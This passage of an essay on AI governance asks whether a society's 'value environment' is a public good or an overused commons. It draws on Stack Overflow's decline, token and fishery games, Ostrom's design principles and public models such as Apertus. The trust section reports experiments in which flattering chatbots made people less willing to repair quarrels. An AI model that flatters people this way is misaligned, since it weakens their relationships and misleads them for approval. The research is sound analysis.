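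According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice-president of community makes a version of this objection, arguing that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge with its disappearance. The argument is convincing for the existing archive, which people now reach partly through chatbots, but less so for the supply of new answers. Models might make up for the missing answers by learning from documentation and code. Programmers would then need fewer public answers, and the decline in new ones would do less harm.

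Public contributions about values may be harder to replace than those about programming. A model can test code by running it, but it has no such test for the aunt's account of nursing two parents at home. Still, people often want sympathy or an argument as well as an answer, so moral conversation may not decline as programming questions have. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, which hosts many of the forums where people ask for personal advice, has seen no comparable decline, though the comparison does not single out those forums.

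### Trust and attention

There is much less evidence on trust. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) warn that if people come to prefer one-sided relationships with AI, norms of reciprocity may weaken across society. They base this argument on smaller studies, and nobody has yet measured the effect on a whole society.

Ordinary reliance on honest people does not subtract from trust, whereas passing off a chatbot's message as one's own is closer to pollution.

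Trust can also decline through neglect. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Trust between a brother and sister needs such repairs, so it could decline even if neither ever received a machine-written message.

Attention is the only one of the four resources that is subtractable in the plainest sense, because an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Machine-written forum posts can also waste it. But attention renews itself every day, and AI can free some of it. When Nguyen and colleagues offered people ready-made answers, the group finished in 60% of the usual time. The effect on the value environment depends on whether people spend the time they save on one another, which these experiments did not measure.

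### Which process the evidence supports

| | Subtraction by use | Pollution | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversity of views** | No evidence | Good evidence in creative work, none for moral views | Good evidence in creative work, none for moral views |
| **Public contributions** | No evidence | Plausible, but a poor explanation of Stack Overflow's decline | Strong evidence in programming, little elsewhere |
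| **Trust** | Unlikely from honest reliance | Plausible but unmeasured | Some evidence from experiments on quarrels |
| **Attention** | True of any single hour, unknown overall | Plausible on forums | Hardly applies, since attention renews itself |

On this evidence, the value environment looks more like a public good that people may be neglecting than like a common-pool resource such as a fishery. Pollution, mainly in the channels through which values spread, still gives the common-pool view some support.

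No experiment here measured whether AI narrows the range of moral views in a community over time, which is the largest gap in the evidence. A study could give randomly chosen towns or congregations free access to a model for a year and track what people there think about caring for old parents, including people who never use the model. It would need to ask them in private and also record what they say in public. If people still held varied views in private but voiced fewer of them in public, neglect would be the likelier cause. If the views of non-users also narrowed, especially among those who read the most AI text, that would point to pollution.

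## Whether the type of good settles how AI values should be governed

A government that mistook an undersupplied public good for an overused commons might restrict use when it needed to encourage contributions. Simple games with made-up numbers can show why the mistake matters, because an extra user does no harm in a public goods game but leaves everyone worse off in a commons game.

### A fifth person in two games

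In the first game, four people hold 10 tokens each. A token is worth 1 to a person who keeps it, or 0.4 to every member, including the giver, if she gives it to the group. If all four give everything, each ends up with 16, compared with 10 if nobody gives. But a player who gives a token always loses 1 and gets back only 0.4, so self-interested players give nothing, which makes this an underprovision problem.

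Suppose the four do give everything, and a fifth person then joins with 10 tokens and keeps them all. He ends up with 26, and the other four still get 16 each. They may resent him, but expelling him would earn them nothing. If they persuaded him to give his tokens too, all five would get 20 each.

The second game is an overuse problem in which four people fish the same lake. Each unit of fish is worth 12 minus the total that everyone takes, since fish get harder to find as the total rises. If each person takes 1.5 units, the total is 6, each unit is worth 6, and each person earns 9, which is the best they can do together. But if three of them stick to 1.5, the fourth can take 3.75 and earn about 14, which cuts the others' earnings to about 5.6 each. If all four try to maximize their own earnings, each takes 2.4 and earns 5.76.

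Adding a fifth self-interested fisher leaves each fisher worse off. Each of the five takes 2 and earns 4. Even if all five cooperated perfectly, each would earn only 7.2, compared with 9 when there are four. Limiting membership therefore protects the fishers, but it doesn't help the people with the tokens.

When the daughter reads other families' accounts of care homes but never writes her own, she is like the fifth person in the first game. A company that fills a carers' forum with machine-written posts is more like the fifth fisher, because it uses up moderators' time and readers' attention.

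Payments could solve either problem, but they would have to reward giving in one game and discourage taking in the other. In the first game, a subsidy of 0.7 for each token given makes giving worthwhile, and a flat charge of 7 per person covers the cost, so each of the four ends up with 16. At the lake, a fee of 4.5 per unit leads self-interested fishers to take 1.5 each, and each earns 9 if they share the fees equally. Applying the lake's remedy to the first problem would be a mistake, because a fee for reading the forum would drive readers away without producing any new accounts of care homes.

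### How people play in the laboratory

People are often less selfish than these calculations assume, and they respond to things the calculations leave out. *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods* (Gächter, Kölle and Quercia, 2022) used the same returns as the first game but gave each of the four players 20 tokens. In one version, players started with the tokens and could give them to a group project, while in the other, the tokens started in the project and players could withdraw them. The payoffs were identical, but in an experiment with 704 Americans, players gave 52% of the tokens in the first version and left only 39% in the project in the second.

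Honesty and tolerance already exist, so protecting them may resemble the second version. Gächter and colleagues make this comparison for democracy and the rule of law, which earlier generations built and later ones have to maintain. If the result carries over, people may put less effort into preserving an inherited culture than into building something new of equal value. That would matter for governance, but the four types of good don't distinguish between maintaining a good and creating one.

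Gächter and colleagues deliberately left subtractability out. In their game, each token put into the project produces 1.6, which the group shares equally. With four players, this is the same as giving each player 0.4. But if four players each put in 10 tokens, producing 64, a fifth person who then claimed an equal share would subtract from the others' benefit, reducing each share from 16 to 12.8. A game with a fixed number of players may therefore not show whether the good is subtractable.

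In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes laboratory games about overuse of a shared resource. Eight players would have done best as a group by putting in a total of 36 tokens. Self-interested players would have put in 64, and the real players at first put in even more. In public goods experiments, people usually start by giving more than self-interest predicts, then gradually give less.

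In *The Role of Rivalry*, Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) compared the two types directly, using games with the same best outcome but different predictions for self-interested players. In the working-paper version, they report that players clearly noticed the difference in rivalry. In both games, play began fairly close to the best outcome and moved towards the one predicted for self-interested players. This conflicts with Ostrom's account of how games about overuse begin, but in both accounts players end up near the self-interested prediction if nothing else changes.

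Letting people talk can change that. When Ostrom's players could discuss the problem face to face, they took less and earned more, although nobody could enforce a promise. Her team built on earlier research into public goods, so discussion can also help with problems other than overuse.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom is best known for showing that people who share a resource can often manage it themselves, without selling it or handing it to the state. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and recorded the rules of 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers. She hoped to find particular rules that went with success, but the rules varied too much, with 112 kinds just for what users could take or do. She therefore looked for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles.

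The table gives the eight principles in simplified form, with an illustration of each from irrigation and a possible counterpart for AI values.

| Principle | Irrigation | The value environment | Does it need subtractability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Clear boundaries** | Everyone knows who may draw water, and from which canal | Nobody can list the members, and communities overlap | Yes, if it limits who may benefit |
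| **2. Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits** | Farmers who get more water do more repairs | A congregation and a city hospital choose different settings | Only for limits on how much people take |
| **3. A say in the rules** | Farmers vote on the rota | Users and non-users help to review a model's defaults | No |
| **4. Monitoring** | Farmers check the canal and one another's gates | Auditors test models and survey people's views | Only for measuring what each person takes |
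| **5. Graduated sanctions** | A first offence brings a small fine | A developer that misleads users gets a warning, then a fine | No |
| **6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes** | A local committee hears complaints | A congregation can challenge how a model describes its beliefs | No |
| **7. The right to organise** | The government recognises the farmers' association | The law lets groups adapt and run their own models | No |
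| **8. Layers of organisation** | Canal groups belong to a district | Schools, towns and countries handle different questions | No |

Limiting who may benefit from a society's honesty, or how often, would not protect it, because relying on honesty doesn't use it up. Limiting people to ten chatbot questions a month would save computing power, and might even lead the daughter to ask her aunt again. Any benefit from that would come from the aunt passing on what she knew, not from the daughter drawing less on a shared stock of norms.

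Giving people a say in the rules, monitoring compliance and resolving disputes make sense for either type of good. People who maintain a village hall need to agree on who cleans it, check that it gets done and settle arguments about the bill, even if the hall always has room for one more person. The seventh principle, recognition of a group's right to govern itself, also carries over easily. Garrido-Merchán, whose taxonomy applies all eight principles to AI, applies this one through the legal recognition of trusts, cooperatives and foundations.

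Even principles that make sense for public goods can be hard to apply to AI values. Farmers can see one another's gates, but most chatbot conversations are private, so monitors would have to test the models themselves or rely on developers' data. People who have never used AI, like the brother, should also have a say in the rules because the norms affect them too, but no developer has a list of them. Sanctions are the most dangerous principle to copy. Fining a developer for deceiving its users is reasonable, but fining a family for holding an unpopular view of care homes would damage the tolerance the rules were meant to protect.

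Ostrom cites a review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás of more than 100 studies of the principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems followed most of the principles and failed ones did not. This is considerable support, but the studies covered common-pool resources, so they can't show whether the principles work for anything else.

### Whether the principles work for other groups

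*Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) argues that the principles suit nearly any group whose members must cooperate towards shared goals. Its version of the second principle is that rewards should match contributions, with no mention of taking from a resource.

The argument rests partly on evolution. Selfish members tend to do better than cooperative ones within a group, but cooperative groups tend to do better than selfish groups. Fair shares, monitoring and sanctions leave members with few ways to get ahead at one another's expense, so their best option is to help the group succeed.

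Their evidence comes mainly from case studies of schools and neighbourhoods. In the Good Behavior Game, children agree on rules of conduct, and teams that mostly keep them win small rewards. In a randomised trial in Baltimore, children who played the game in their first two years of school were less likely to have been suspended or diagnosed with conduct disorder by sixth grade. At the Regents Academy in Binghamton, New York, staff deliberately applied the principles to teenagers who had failed at least three classes in the previous year. By the end of the year, the students did about as well in state exams as the average student in the district, and much better than a randomised comparison group.

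The results are impressive, but each programme combined several principles with other changes. The Regents Academy also tried to make students feel safe and to make lessons enjoyable from day to day, so we can't tell how much the principles contributed to its success. Wilson and colleagues call for more systematic study.

A school also has a list of its students, and nearly everyone there wants them to pass. The daughter and her aunt don't agree on what a better value environment would be. The principles might help them argue more productively, but can't give them the shared goal the theory assumes. The principles may also be unnecessary within the family, since Wilson and colleagues note that close relatives and proven friends often cooperate without monitoring or sanctions.

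Wikipedia is a closer comparison, because anyone can read an article without using it up. Forte, Larco and Bruckman (2009), in *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance*, interviewed 20 people with various responsibilities on the English-language site and found that its governance was becoming more decentralised. Groups of editors who know a subject agree on their own standards for writing about it. Editors who break the rules of conduct are warned first and can eventually be banned.

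The first principle had to change to fit digital commons. Linåker and Runeson (2022) explain in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* that in studies of Wikipedia and of Drupal, an open-source program for building websites, the boundary mainly concerns who may contribute and doesn't limit who may read or use the result. They also looked for all eight principles in three data-sharing projects, including one on Swedish job advertisements. They conclude that a natural commons has to regulate consumption, while a digital one has to encourage both use and contributions. The scarce resources are the labour and computing needed to maintain the data.

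That conclusion fits the value environment well, but it rests on a reinterpretation of existing case studies. Researchers also need to study failed projects to find out whether the principles cause success. *GitHub OSS Governance File Dataset* (2023), which collects governance documents from open-source projects, notes that the principles still need a proper test in that setting.

Schweik and English (2013), in *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, compared open-source software projects that succeeded with ones that failed. They classified about 174,000 projects hosted on SourceForge and surveyed 1,403 developers. A project counted as a success after three meaningful releases of software that at least a few people found useful. About 14% had succeeded by 2009, and developers had abandoned 70%.

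The results give mixed support to Ostrom's ideas. Most projects, both successful and abandoned, had a "benevolent dictator" who made the main decisions, so giving everybody a say did not distinguish the successes from the failures. However, most teams had only one to three developers and little need for formal governance, and successful projects adopted more formal rules as they grew. The number of downloads was the best predictor of success after a first release. This may partly reflect quality, since good software attracts users, but Schweik and English argue that a larger user community also helps projects succeed, because users report errors and some become contributors. In a fishery, by contrast, an additional user helps only if he also looks after the resource.

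Self-government also has dangers. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, found entrenched leaders and unequal participation in many online projects of this kind. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares Wikipedias in closely related languages, including the Croatian one, which nationalist administrators controlled for much of the 2010s. A similar faction could take over a local group that sets a model's values, and outsiders who respected the group's independence might be slow to intervene. The Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons* questions whether copying most of the principles would be enough online, because social software has power differences and hostile incentives built into its design.

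The principles may also help with pollution. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) compares the international trade in electronic waste with the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, where faulty code is the pollutant. Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 email threads in which maintainers had rejected proposed changes, and in 22 of them the maintainers suggested a fix. Contributors who repeatedly act in bad faith can be banned. In 2021, Linux's leaders banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has 191 parties but no means of enforcing its rules, and electronic waste traders often evade them.

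Zhou and Ianchenko conclude that systems with more of the principles control pollution better. Two cases are far too few to establish this, especially since Zhou and Ianchenko didn't measure how much pollution either system prevented. The two systems also differ in that every change to Linux needs a maintainer's approval. A forum's moderators can likewise check posts before they appear, but this kind of control doesn't carry over to AI values, because nobody approves the norms that spread through a society.

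The principles therefore seem most useful for groups with identifiable members and a common task, such as a forum, a school or a congregation that runs its own model. No one knows how well they would work for a whole society's moral culture.

### Many centres of decision

Polycentric governance, meaning governance by many independent centres of decision, is older than the theory of common-pool resources and has a different origin, although people sometimes treat it as part of that theory. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe city services. A typical American metropolitan area had many separate public bodies, which reformers considered chaotic and wanted to replace with a single government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that independent bodies can work as a system if they compete, make contracts with one another and have ways to settle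 conflicts.

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police services in 80 metropolitan areas and rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. Areas with many departments did better at services such as patrols, while areas with few producers did better at laboratory work and radio communication. Local safety is a public good, so the case for many centres of governance doesn't depend on the good being subtractable.

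A similar division of labour might suit AI. Training a large model is expensive, like running a crime laboratory, so a few organisations could do it for everybody. Schools, congregations and hospitals could then choose their own value settings, as towns organise their own patrols. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) apply polycentric governance to AI in a similar way, arguing that people with lasting moral disagreements can live together without first agreeing on one set of values for every system.

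Ostrom gives three reasons why having many centres of decision-making worked well for cities, and they apply to AI to different degrees. Small and medium-sized cities were better at monitoring performance, and a school might notice poor advice sooner than a distant regulator. Small communities could hire a larger producer and change the contract if they were unhappy, and a hospital can do the same with a developer. Dissatisfied residents could also move to another town. Switching chatbots is easier than moving house, but the daughter would still live in a society with the same norms.

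Many centres may also be less independent than they look. If fifty towns each choose their own chatbot, but all fifty run on the same model with the same defaults, the chatbots share one set of values. A regulator would need to check whether the chatbots give different answers.

### The remedies each type suggests

Each type of good has a usual remedy, and all of them could apply to some part of the AI system or its effects.

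| If the good is | The usual remedy | What it could do about AI values | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Competition and consumer protection | Let customers compare value settings and switch | People who are not customers |
| **A toll good** | Membership rules | Let a group choose settings for the model it pays for | Anyone outside the group |
| **A common-pool resource** | Limits on harmful use | Reduce machine-written posts and deception | Contributions that people never make |
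| **A public good** | Subsidy, minimum standards and public models | Support people and projects that add to a shared culture | Disagreement over which additions are improvements |

Competition and consumer protection are suitable ways to govern access to models. A regulator could require developers to publish their value settings, as food companies list ingredients. The daughter could then find out whether her chatbot tends to recommend care homes. But if customers prefer flattery, better information and more competition may just help them find models that flatter them.

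Membership rules suit a congregation that pays for its own model. Members could vote on the model's settings, and those who dislike the result could leave. But what members learn from the model will affect how they treat neighbours who had no vote.

Limits on use make sense where use does damage, as when people pass off a chatbot's words as their own. A forum could require labels on machine-written posts or restrict their number.

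Subsidies suit contributions that people neglect to make. A town could pay for carers' groups, record the experiences of people like the aunt, or fund the moderators of a forum. In Barrett's classification, these are aggregate efforts, so many small grants may achieve more than one large project.

A minimum standard is less ambitious. If a rule made each of the four people in the token game give at least 5 tokens, each would end up with 13, which is better than 10 but short of 16. For AI, a standard could forbid chatbots to pose as human, which a regulator can check. An enforceable standard for wise advice about a parent would be much harder to write.

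Sometimes either diagnosis leads to a workable remedy. A forum that gets more doubtful posts than its moderators can check could accept fewer posts, which treats the forum as overused, or recruit more moderators, which treats moderation as underprovided. The type of good can't settle which remedy is better, because that depends on what moderators cost and how many useful posts a limit would keep out.

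The type of good also doesn't settle who should decide, as with fisheries. A government can pay for contributions by funding many groups that disagree with one another, and the members of an overused forum could set its limits themselves.

### Whether a public model would help

Governments can also supply models themselves. A leading example is Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss federal universities (EPFL and ETH Zurich) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anyone can download its weights, and its developers documented its training data and methods. They also wrote a charter to guide its answers, drawing on Swiss traditions such as consensus-building and federalism.

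Like other published weights, these weights are close to a public good, but an open licence doesn't make a system usable by people who lack the data, computers or expertise it requires. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, examines this gap through interviews and a survey of 37 people.

"Digital public good" is also a formal label. The Digital Public Goods Alliance gives it to open software, data and content that meet certain safeguards and support the UN's development goals. According to the July 2026 report, no AI system had yet received it. The university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes in a foreword that "open" describes a system's licence and "public good" describes who benefits. Samuelson's term is narrower, because a good can be available to everybody and still harm some of them. The label would therefore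 not show that a model had improved a society's values. The report also rejects the assumption that what benefits the public in one country will do so everywhere.

A public model mainly widens access, though it could also improve the value environment indirectly. Researchers can inspect an open model and may find moral leanings that a private company would not have disclosed. Congregations and schools can adapt it, which might preserve some variety. It might also put pressure on commercial developers to explain their own settings. These benefits depend on people using the model or learning from it, and a public model that few people choose would have little effect on anyone's norms.

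If most of a country used one public model, its defaults would reach as many people as a dominant company's, and the state would have influence over those defaults. A charter based on consensus might appeal to the daughter but seem evasive to an aunt who thinks duty to parents is not open to compromise. Independent management and several competing public models would reduce these risks but cost more.

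A public model could also make neglect worse. If it gives the daughter free advice at midnight, she has as little reason to ring her aunt or ask on the forum as she would with a commercial chatbot. People who could not previously afford good advice would gain a great deal, which may be reason enough to build the model. But if the aim is to keep people sharing varied moral experience, the money might be better spent on carers' groups, oral histories and forum moderators.
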